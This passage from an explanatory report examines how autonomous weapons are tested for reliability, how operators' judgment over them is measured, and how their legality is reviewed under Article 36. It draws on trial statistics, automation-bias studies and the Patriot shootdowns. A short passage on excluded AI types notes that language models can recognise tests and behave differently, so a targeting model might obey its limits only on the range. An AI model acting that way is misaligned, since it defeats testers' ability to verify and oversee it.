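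*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that X-62A testing at the time lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since made progress on sensors. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. A related safety filter had passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, even when pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, but *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that a person was flying the aircraft in those tests.

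### What a run of clean trials proves

The 299-trial test of the stop command was one case of a general rule. If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict another, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

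Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The table also shows how many trials testers need if they decide in advance to allow one failure.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
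| Fails less than 0.01% of the time | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

The X-62A flew at least 21 times without a safety pilot having to take over. By this formula, those flights rule out only a takeover rate above about 13% per flight. Even that overstates the evidence, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, so they did not all test the same system.

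Live trials of a weapon soon become unaffordable. If each munition cost $50,000, firing 2,995 of them would cost about $150 million. Testers could reuse munitions by breaking off each dive before impact, but they would still need range time, crews and targets. As with the stop command, a good weapon may fail the test. One that goes wrong only once in 10,000 launches has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials.

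Bayesian statistics, which the Department of Defense guidebook recommends, can reduce the number of live trials by counting earlier evidence. If testers treat 100,000 clean simulated flights as equal to 1,000 live ones, they need only about 2,000 live flights to support "below 0.1%". But that equivalence is a judgment, and a simulation that contains no harvesters provides no evidence about them, however many times testers run it.

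Repeated trials reveal more about a weapon's mechanical parts than about its learned recogniser, because the recogniser's results are less independent from one trial to the next. A fin motor may fail at random, so 100 dives at the same tractor test it 100 times. The recogniser will probably give nearly the same answer on every dive if the light and angle are similar, so those dives test it little more than once.

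Suppose testers fly 3,000 clean trials, 100 at each of 30 sites. If the site completely determines the recogniser's answer, they really have 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. In practice the results at one site will be only partly alike. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ, between 0 and 1. With *m* trials at each site, a rough estimate of the effective number of trials is:

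Effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, which supports a claim of "below 1.1%". Flying the same number of trials as 10 at each of 300 sites would be equivalent to about 1,580. Testers therefore learn more from adding a new site than from spending another day at one they have already used.

The formula also assumes that trials resemble real missions. Suppose 1% of missions take place in snow near harvesters, and the munition fails in half of those and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If the test range has neither snow nor harvesters, the munition could pass 2,995 trials there and appear to fail less than 0.1% of the time.

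### Civilians and enemies on a test range

Some conditions can't be recreated on a test range, because testers are not allowed to have a real family drive past while an armed munition searches for targets. They can use dummies or remote-controlled cars instead, or disarm the munition and use actors. But actors follow instructions and know they are safe. Civilians under attack may run towards a tank because their house is behind it, hide under a net that looks like military camouflage, or drive at high speed with their lights off.

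Recorded footage from a war zone is more realistic and could show how the recogniser handles a crowded road. But it can't show how people respond to the munition, because the people filmed never saw one. Drivers might scatter when they hear a munition overhead, for example, which would change the scene. Simulated crowds can also scatter, but only in the ways their programmers anticipated.

A real enemy is also hard to simulate. Testers can hire a team to play the enemy and adapt between trials, which is much better than using stationary targets. But the team has limited time, must follow safety rules and can only guess what a real opponent would do. A real enemy may study wreckage for months and has far more to gain from finding a way to defeat the weapon.

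The 3/*n* rule works only if conditions turn up in the field about as often as in the trials, and an enemy can choose the conditions. If one painted pattern in 10,000 makes the munition dive at a decoy, random testing will probably never find it. If the enemy finds that pattern and paints it on every decoy, the failure rate against decoys could jump from almost zero to almost 100%. When testing against deliberate deception, testers learn more from how long a skilled team takes to fool the weapon than from an average failure rate.

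### Choosing a pass mark

The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires only "appropriate" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, according to DoD ManTech's summary. It leaves "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" to work overseen by the under secretary for research. That office's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems would be a natural place to publish them. Its chapter on quantified risk explains how to plot failures over time and estimate when a weapon will reach a "suitable level of performance", but gives no figure for that level.

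The Pentagon's operational testers have had the same difficulty, and in October 2023 their office, DOT&E, was still trying to define adequate testing for AI, according to *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023). Alexander, an official there, also warned that the services might field AI before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. The Department of Defense manual, issued 14 months later, requires test organisations to define their own criteria for adequacy. Its examples include how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the real environment. These criteria help testers judge whether they have covered enough conditions, but not how many failures are acceptable.

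The Pentagon could publish a method for setting a maximum failure rate for each weapon, even though no single rate would suit them all. For example, if an army expects to launch 10,000 munitions and officials decide that more than 10 wrong strikes would be unacceptable, the maximum failure rate is 0.1%. Officials using this method would have to state how many wrong strikes they would accept, which may be why they prefer words like "appropriate".

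That 0.1% is an absolute threshold. The alternative is a relative threshold, which requires the new weapon to perform at least as well as trained people or the weapon it replaces. The Department of Defense guidebook favours human performance as a baseline but notes that suitable human standards may not exist, that some depend on expert opinion, and that tools for applying them are still in development.

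A relative threshold seems fair, because rejecting a munition that makes fewer mistakes than the artillery it would replace could lead to more civilian deaths. But it requires many trials. Suppose human crews strike the wrong object in 2% of attacks and the munition does so in 1%. For an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 1,800 trials of the munition and 1,800 of the crews. Comparing the munition with a fixed limit of 2% would take only about 1,000 trials.

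The result also depends on which people the testers choose. Tired crews at night set a lower standard than instructors on a familiar range. The risks can differ even when error rates are equal. Two crews often make different mistakes, whereas a thousand munitions running the same model may all mistake the same type of local tractor for a tank. If the munition is so cheap that the army launches it ten times as often, an equal error rate per launch means ten times as many wrong strikes.

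A sensible policy would use both kinds of threshold. The munition would have to perform at least as well as the weapon it replaces and stay below fixed limits for its worst errors, such as diving at a marked ambulance. Without the fixed limits, a munition could pass just by matching a poor existing weapon.

The guidebook describes task-based certification, in which a system qualifies for one task at a time, as a trainee pilot does. The munition might first qualify for open farmland in summer and later for forests or snow. Testers can also plot how often it fails as engineers fix its faults. If it fails 12 times in the first hundred flights, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, testers might expect one or two failures in the fourth. That forecast holds only if the conditions stay the same, because most models used for such forecasts do not account for a change of environment. A move from desert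 to woodland could raise the count to 12 again.

### The kinds of AI that the manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the methods for testing it are the most mature. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and receives numerical rewards for good results, which is how the X-62A's agents learned. Generative AI produces text, images, computer code or plans.

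The exclusion does not ban these kinds of AI from weapons, and the 2023 directive still requires weapons that use them to be tested. But operational testers do not have the manual's detailed procedures for these weapons. According to the manual, it will be updated when methods for the excluded types mature. The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing does not exclude them, so developmental testers have somewhat more guidance. The June 2026 White House memorandum also ordered standard test methods, due by 3 October, which could provide some of the missing guidance.

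**Long chains of decisions.** Testers can mark a recogniser's answer right or wrong. An agent that flies an aircraft is harder to test because it might make ten decisions a second, or 1,800 in a three-minute fight, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. If each decision had a 0.01% chance of causing a serious error, independently of the others, only about 84% of fights would be free of such errors. Testers also have no list of correct decisions to check against, because several turns may be reasonable at any moment and a bad one may do no harm until a minute later.

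Long chains also make tests harder to repeat. Valpiani told Prince that a machine-learning system can do the same task twice with completely different outcomes. Even with a frozen model, a gust of wind early in a flight changes every later input, so two flights that start the same way can end very differently.

Testers can't list every input that a generative model might receive, because a commander could word an order in many ways and the model might receive it with any combination of other orders, maps and reports. They can check particular cases, such as whether the model responds in the same way to "Hold fire until the convoy clears the bridge" and "You may fire once the convoy is off the bridge", which look like the same order. The first order is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the last truck must have left the bridge or that the convoy must be a safe distance away. A person might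 ask which was meant, so testers would need to find out whether the model responds with a question or acts on one of the two meanings.

**Emergent behaviour in groups** arises from interactions and isn't directly programmed by anyone. Suppose twenty munitions share information, and each becomes more confident that an object is a tank when another munition dives at it. One munition mistakes a tractor for a tank and dives, which raises the others' confidence above the threshold for attacking, and five more follow. Testing each munition alone would have revealed only the first error. Twenty munitions form 190 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so testers can't try every combination. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing single components first, then whole weapons and then teams, but acknowledges that even integration tests may not reveal every emergent behaviour.

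**Different behaviour under test.** Large language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and some have then behaved differently. A generative model that plans attacks could therefore follow its limits on the test range and ignore them elsewhere, which isn't a concern with a simple tank recogniser. If it did, 2,995 clean trials would show only how it behaves on the range. Testers can make trials look like ordinary missions, replay real orders and compare the model's behaviour in exercises with its behaviour in operations. None of these methods guarantees that the model can't distinguish a test from a real mission, so testers would also want limits on the weapon that work whatever the model outputs.

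## Testing whether people can exercise judgment over the weapon

An operator with a stop button can limit a weapon regardless of what its model outputs, but the 299 trials of the stop command do not test the operator. To judge operators, testers first need to know what operators are supposed to be able to do.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still the latest published text, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets some requirements that are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the weapon's. The interface must also give clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must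 certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to it.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". If an operator misreads a cluttered screen and lets a gun turret shoot down a friendly helicopter, that counts as a failure of the weapon, and its designers had a duty to minimise such failures.

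The rules on stopping an attack are looser. Only operator-supervised weapons must let a person end an engagement in time to prevent unacceptable damage. For other autonomous weapons, neither the rule on deactivation procedures nor the "governable" principle specifies how late in an attack a person must be able to intervene. A programme might therefore argue that a munition with a thirty-minute timer and no radio complies.

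The directive deliberately sets no fixed level of judgment, so testers have no standard pass mark. According to Just Security, the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. The programme has to specify in advance which decisions a person will make, with what information and in how much time. Testers can then check whether people can make those decisions under those conditions.

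The rewrite ordered in June 2026 could change the standard. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the new text limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

### How "judgment" differs from "control" and "in the loop"

A human "in the loop" selects or approves each target, while a human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can intervene. Both terms describe the person's role, not how well they perform it.

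"Meaningful human control" is meant to describe the quality of the human role, but states have not agreed on a definition. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) offers one of the more precise versions, with levels adapted from research on how people supervise machines. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At two lower levels, a program picks the target and a person either approves it or has a short time to veto it. Sharkey, who chairs a group of academics campaigning for arms control on robots, considers both lower levels inadequate because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

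*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies three ways to exercise control: limiting the weapon itself, limiting the environment in which forces use it, and having people interact with it during use. For the loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles, a list of permitted targets limits the weapon, and the five-kilometre square limits the environment. If the soldier cannot contact the munition after launch, the third kind of control is missing.

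The American phrase allows such a weapon, because people can exercise judgment while designing it and planning its use. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says the aim is to ensure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote an American delegation's argument that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment, even though that operator is in the loop.

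The argument is sound, but it also applies to the American standard, because drawing a square on a map doesn't prove judgment any more than pressing a button does. In both cases, testers have to find out whether the person would have decided differently if the facts had been different.

### Turning the manual's list into measurements

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires a programme's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating how people and the weapon work together. The manual lists what to evaluate but lets testers choose the measurements. The table gives suggested measurements for the turret that guards a base against drones.

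| What testers evaluate | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Whether users can predict the weapon's actions | Pause a simulated attack at random moments, ask what the turret will do next, and count the correct answers. Score familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately |
| Whether users can interpret its decisions | Ask why the turret chose a target, and compare the answer with its log |
| Whether users notice unexpected behaviour | Make the turret mislabel a friendly drone without warning. Count how many such faults operators notice, and how often they report a fault that isn't there |
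| Whether users react in time | Measure the time from the first visible sign of a fault until the turret stops, and the share of faults stopped before it fires |
| Whether users have confidence in the weapon | Compare how often they let it fire when it is right and when it is wrong |
| Workload | Add targets until operators begin to miss faults |
| Instructions and resources | Train new operators with only the standard course and handbook, then repeat the other tests |

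The row on confidence is the most direct test of whether operators are pressing the button by reflex. Operators who let the turret fire at 98% of hostile drones and 95% of friendly ones are barely telling the two apart. More confidence isn't always better, because well-calibrated trust means relying on the weapon where it is reliable and questioning it where it is not.

The manual defines workload as "how much work the system can handle". A contractor could report that the turret's computer tracks 200 drones at once, which doesn't measure how much the operator can handle. But testers can insist on measuring the operator too, because the same list treats the human as part of the system and another paragraph calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators".

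The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that questionnaires about users' opinions are not enough, and that reaction time and accuracy may miss important parts of human performance. It recommends measuring whether operators perceive the situation, understand it and can predict what will happen next, and checking who is in charge at each moment. In one of its examples, a team analysed the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network after the mandatory safety reviews but before test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

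### One operator and three alerts

Suppose the turret alerts its operator ten seconds before it fires at a drone, and the operator needs six seconds to judge whether the drone is hostile. With one alert, the operator has four seconds to spare. Three simultaneous alerts would require 18 seconds, so the operator can judge only one drone before the turret fires at all three. If the operator divides the time equally, each drone gets about 3.3 seconds, which is too little to judge any of them properly. The operator still has a working stop button for every shot, but their supervision is mostly nominal.

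The spacing of the alerts matters as much as their number. If the second alert comes two seconds after the first, the operator finishes the first drone at six seconds and the second at twelve, just as its ten seconds run out. If the gap is any shorter, the operator can't finish both in time. A test with one alert every 20 seconds would never reveal this problem. But if alerts come at random at the same average rate of three a minute, almost one in ten arrives less than two seconds after the one before.

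The six seconds is also an average. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, the operator will take more than ten seconds about once in 44 single alerts. Testers should report the slow decisions as well as the average, and include the time the turret takes to respond to a command.

To find the point at which supervision breaks down, a test has to vary:

- the number of alerts and the gaps between them
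- the warning time
- how hard it is to tell friendly drones from hostile ones
- how long the operator has been on duty, and what other jobs they are doing
- the quality of the radio link and the sensor picture
- how often the turret is wrong, and whether the operator expects it to be

The last item is the hardest to reproduce. In the field, the turret might be wrong once in 500 alerts, and an operator who has seen 499 correct ones may have stopped checking. Testers can't run thousands of alerts for each fault, so they tend to insert faults more often. An operator who meets a fault every ten minutes keeps checking, so the test will overestimate how well operators catch faults in the field.

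Testers could instead give many operators a long, ordinary shift with one surprise fault near the end. If 59 operators chosen at random from those who will use the turret all caught the fault, testers could claim with 95% confidence that more than 95% of such operators would catch it in those conditions. Each operator can be surprised only once, so the test requires many soldiers and much of their time.

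Designers choose whether a turret fires or holds fire when the operator runs out of time. Firing by default will mean shooting at drones nobody has judged, but waiting for approval will let some attackers through. Testers should try both settings and report wrong shots and missed attackers separately.

### What experiments have found about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. Several experiments have measured it in military scenarios, although mostly with civilian participants.

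Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two such experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with 558 participants in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, which made them considerably less accurate. The participants were students and people recruited online, and they saw the images too briefly to be sure. A trained operator who can look at the sensor picture again should do better, but militaries should test this.

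Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust the turret more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Tests should therefore include newly trained operators as well as experts.

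Professionals don't always defer to the machine. In a 2023 experiment by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, 124 Dutch police officers mostly trusted AI recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no clear difference. Operators who accept only advice they already agree with get little benefit from the machine when they are wrong, which is a different problem from deferring too much.

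Telling people how reliable a machine is can help them decide when to rely on it. In a 2009 study by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, 24 participants did a simulated combat-identification task with an automated aid. They relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how often its "unknown" response was correct. But for a learned system, the army may have only an average error rate, measured in conditions unlike those it now faces.

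Testers can't apply any of these percentages directly to a weapon, but the percentages are a reason to include wrong recommendations in tests. Otherwise, an operator who always agrees with the machine would appear to have perfect judgment.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad, and the Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and fired.

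They had about one minute to decide, far longer than the turret's operator in the example. But the board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, apparently to prepare for a possible shot. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. Testers might have exposed the misunderstanding by pausing an exercise to ask participants what would happen if they made the launchers ready.

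Testing had revealed part of the problem. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, found that in earlier operational tests the Patriot had sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Later software upgrades did not adequately fix this, and operators' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification transponders had also performed poorly in training exercises. The failure therefore lay more in how the Army and the wider military responded to the results than in the test findings themselves.

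The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, giving the system perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With so many chances, even a very low error rate could lead to a shootdown. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the war, so the two friendly aircraft made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew that had practised mainly against real attacks would have had little reason to expect so many false ones.

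Jeffrey Ding uses the Patriot as one of several cases in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. Ding argues that explanations of such accidents focus too much on the operators and their organisation, and neglect how the military bought and developed the software. When developers settle the requirements early and hear little from operators until the end, they build in confusing displays and bad defaults that crews have to work around. The Patriot's known but uncorrected faults fit this argument well. The software faults don't excuse the training, since better-prepared crews might have held their fire even with the same software.

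This suggests that testers of an autonomous weapon should let ordinary operators try the interface while engineers can still change it, and record what happens to each fault the operators report. In a realistic trial, testers would also recreate situations the Patriot crews faced, such as a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder descending towards the battery, and count how many crews hold fire.

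### When human intervention makes results worse

People make deadly mistakes with weapons too. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to get it from separate readouts, which made the mistake easier to make.

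The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) argues that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. Automated targeting may be more accurate, and soldiers have less reason to fire quickly in self-defence when a machine can take the first shot from the enemy in their place. These possible benefits would have to be demonstrated for each weapon.

Adding a person to a good machine can also lower performance. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

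Whether intervention helps a weapon depends on which mistakes matter most. In an invented case, a weapon chooses 1,000 targets, of which 980 are right and 20 wrong. An operator who can only veto stops half of the wrong attacks and 5% of the right ones:

| | No operator | Operator with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks | 20 | 10 |
| Right attacks stopped | 0 | 49 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 59 |
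| Accuracy | 98.0% | 94.1% |

If testers reported only accuracy, removing the operator would look better, even though the operator halves the number of wrong attacks. Letting 49 tanks escape may be acceptable for a munition that hunts tanks, but 49 drones getting past a turret could kill many people on the base. An operator who can order attacks as well as veto them may add wrong ones, so testers should measure the two powers separately.

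When there is too little time for a useful veto, people have to exercise judgment earlier. The turret's commander could set the hours and areas in which it may fire, and switch it off when friendly aircraft are due. The soldier with the loitering munition makes nearly every decision before launch. For weapons with no human in the loop, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing whether they operate reliably within what the human commanded, but the human's command also needs testing.

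Testers could give 30 officers the munition's handbook and test results, and maps of places where the testers have already run trials. The officers would decide whether to launch in each place and estimate how many wrong dives to expect. If they predict one wrong dive in 100 where the trials produced ten, they don't understand the weapon well enough to decide where to use it, even if its controls are clear.

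## Reviewing the weapon's legality

Before an army uses the munition in a war, lawyers must decide whether its use would be lawful, and under what conditions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which has more than 170 parties, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review must cover the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state, so two allies that have joined different treaties can reach different answers about the same weapon.

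The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it has reviewed its new weapons since 1974. Wood and Hamilton note that a general Pentagon directive on acquisition, 5000.01, now requires the reviews. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the United States treats the reviews as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Israel, which is also not a party, calls legal reviews the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but has not accepted a customary duty to conduct them.

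The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives a duty for every state to review its weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige their parties to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees, but points out that this duty is narrower than Article 36. It requires a review only before fielding, and only against the law of war, whereas Article 36 applies from the moment a state starts studying a weapon. A British lawyer should therefore be involved while engineers are still choosing the munition's camera. American policy comes close to the same result for this munition, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development.

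Most parties to the Protocol probably don't comply. Buchan, citing The Strategist's 2019 article *Keeping up with conflict*, says fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, the Australian law professor Rain Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have since formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for its reviewers. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Even if it were 40, more than three-quarters of the parties would still be failing to meet a binding obligation.

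### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no method of review, but most reviewing states follow something like the ICRC's 2006 guide. Sanders and Copeland (2020), who were both legal officers in the Australian Army, summarise the guide in four parts in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

**Defining the weapon and its normal use.** The reviewer first decides what belongs to the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland told a UN meeting in 2017 that a review of a missile must consider a targeting sensor that is a critical part of the missile. By the same reasoning, the munition's recogniser is part of the weapon. The reviewer then describes the weapon's normal or expected use, for example attacks on armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight, within a five-kilometre square and for up to thirty minutes. A state need not foresee every misuse,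 so this description largely determines the result. A programme that leaves harvest season out of the description will get an easier review, so the lawyer should compare the description with the army's actual plans.

Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, meaning equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan argues that this includes Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli programs that suggest people and buildings as targets, even though humans make the final decisions. On that reading, Britain would have to review the program that gives an intelligence officer a ranked list of targets. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers might never see the program if it were not part of a weapon system.

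**Specific bans.** Treaties prohibit certain weapons outright, including chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and the munition carries an ordinary explosive charge. If the army replaced that charge with bomblets, a British reviewer would probably have to reject the weapon, because Britain has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States has not joined, so an American reviewer would not have to.

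The rule against **unnecessary suffering** protects enemy soldiers from injuries that serve no military purpose. Reviewers rely on ballistic and medical evidence about the warhead. Autonomy makes almost no difference to this part of the review, because an anti-tank warhead injures a crew in the same way whether a gunner or target-recognition software selected the tank.

**Indiscriminate nature.** A weapon is unlawful if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. For an artillery shell, the evidence mostly covers how far it lands from the aiming point and how widely it throws fragments. For the munition, the evidence must also cover the recogniser. A munition that could not tell tanks from vans anywhere would fail this test. One that can tell them apart well in a desert but badly on farmland is not indiscriminate by nature,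 although using it on farmland may still be unlawful.

Reviewers also consider wider questions of law and policy, including the Martens clause. Under this clause, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself.

The reviewer can then recommend that the state reject the weapon, accept it, or accept it with conditions. Conditional acceptance is the most likely result for an autonomous weapon. In an example from Sanders and Copeland, a drone identifies targets well enough from 300 metres in clear air, but has to come within 30 metres when there is smoke. The reviewer would restrict its use accordingly, and somebody would have to build a way to enforce the restriction. The restriction is fairly secure if the drone can detect smoke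 and hold its fire, but less so if it appears only in a handbook and depends on an officer remembering it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

States may assign the legal review to a standing committee, a ministry official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review complex AI, because no engineers would be nearby to consult. The reviewer has to understand how the developers trained the model, what the testers did and what their results mean, but doesn't need to be an engineer.

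For the munition, a reviewer would want at least:

- error rates for each terrain and season in the description of normal use, with the number of trials behind each
- a list of the objects that the munition wrongly attacked or tried to attack
- evidence that it stays within its limits of area and time, including under jamming
- results from trials with typical soldiers, showing whether they can predict where it will go wrong

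Good test results may not be enough to show that a weapon complies with the law. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a neural network distinguishes soldiers from civilians so well, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". That goes a little too far, since a low error rate in varied and realistic trials is evidence even without an explanation. But without one, it is harder to know how far the result applies beyond the test conditions.

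Buchan would put the burden on the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to confine the weapon to defence, limit it to stable surroundings or require direct human control throughout. If no such restriction is possible or sufficient, the state must not field the weapon.

### The narrow view and the wide view

Lawyers disagree about how much a review must cover when a machine does part of the targeting.

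On the narrow view, reviewers ask whether forces could lawfully use the weapon in its normal role. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern particular attacks, so commanders and their legal advisers apply them later. A lawyer who reviews a rifle does not ask whether soldiers will shoot civilians with it. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, argued in 2013 that an autonomous weapon unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself if forces can use it where there are no civilians. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes a similar approach. Its main questions for a review are whether the weapon is specifically banned, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. It states that the rules on attacks apply to people, not weapons.

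A rifle's reviewer can leave out the rules on attacks because a trained soldier, whom a court can punish, will apply them. On the wide view, the review must cover those rules when a computer takes over the soldier's decisions. Sanders and Copeland give the example of a heavy machine gun, which needs only the four-part review if a human fires it. If a computer fires the same gun in self-defence, the reviewer has to consider in detail whether it would avoid attacking people who are surrendering, tell civilians from combatants and allow for precautions. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, likewise conclude that reviews of AI used in targeting must assess compliance with targeting law. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, has argued that reviewers of autonomous weapons must consider the targeting rules that a commander would otherwise apply.

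Under the ICRC's 2006 guide, proportionality is mainly a matter for commanders in the field, but reviewers should consider it as far as they can foresee the weapon's effects.

The munition would easily pass a narrow review, because its warhead breaks no rule and it could be used lawfully in deserts that have enemy tanks but no tractors. But a much worse munition, one that dived at every tractor it detected, would also pass, since it too could be used lawfully there.

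A wide review would go through the likely conditions one at a time. Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix of legal rules and surroundings. For distinction, with invented results, it might look like this:

| Conditions | Test evidence | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert, daylight | 400 attacks at varied sites, none on a civilian object | Lawful for up to thirty minutes |
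| Farmland, spring | 3 of 200 attacks on tractors | Lawful only if a soldier approves each target |
| Farmland, harvest | 22 of 200 attacks on harvesters | Prohibited |
| Snow | No trials | Prohibited until tested |
| Town | Misses most people standing near vehicles | Prohibited |

The two kinds of review could therefore use the same trials and produce very different documents. Reviewers taking the narrow approach would approve the munition and leave the question of the harvesters to the army's operational lawyers, while those taking the wide approach would include guidance for commanders on where not to use it.

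Both sides can appeal to the text of Article 36. It requires a check against "this Protocol", which contains the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and it covers even weapons whose use would be unlawful in only some circumstances. Defenders of the narrow view can answer that any weapon can be used unlawfully, since anyone can aim a rifle at a child, and that a review would never end if it had to list every such use.

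The answer works for rifles but less well for the munition. Any soldier knows it is wrong to shoot a child, but nobody would guess that a munition confuses one type of harvester with a tank. The test reports contain that information, and the reviewer has months to read them, while the commander may have an hour. The wide view therefore seems better suited to weapons that choose their own targets.

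Filling in the matrix takes many more trials, though, and an unqualified entry such as "lawful" may tempt a commander to stop thinking. A desert marked "lawful", for example, might have a refugee camp in it that week. Buchan describes the review as a way of informing commanders about lawful use, which is probably the best way to treat the matrix, since it can rule places out but can't approve a particular attack.

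### Why the law supplies no pass mark

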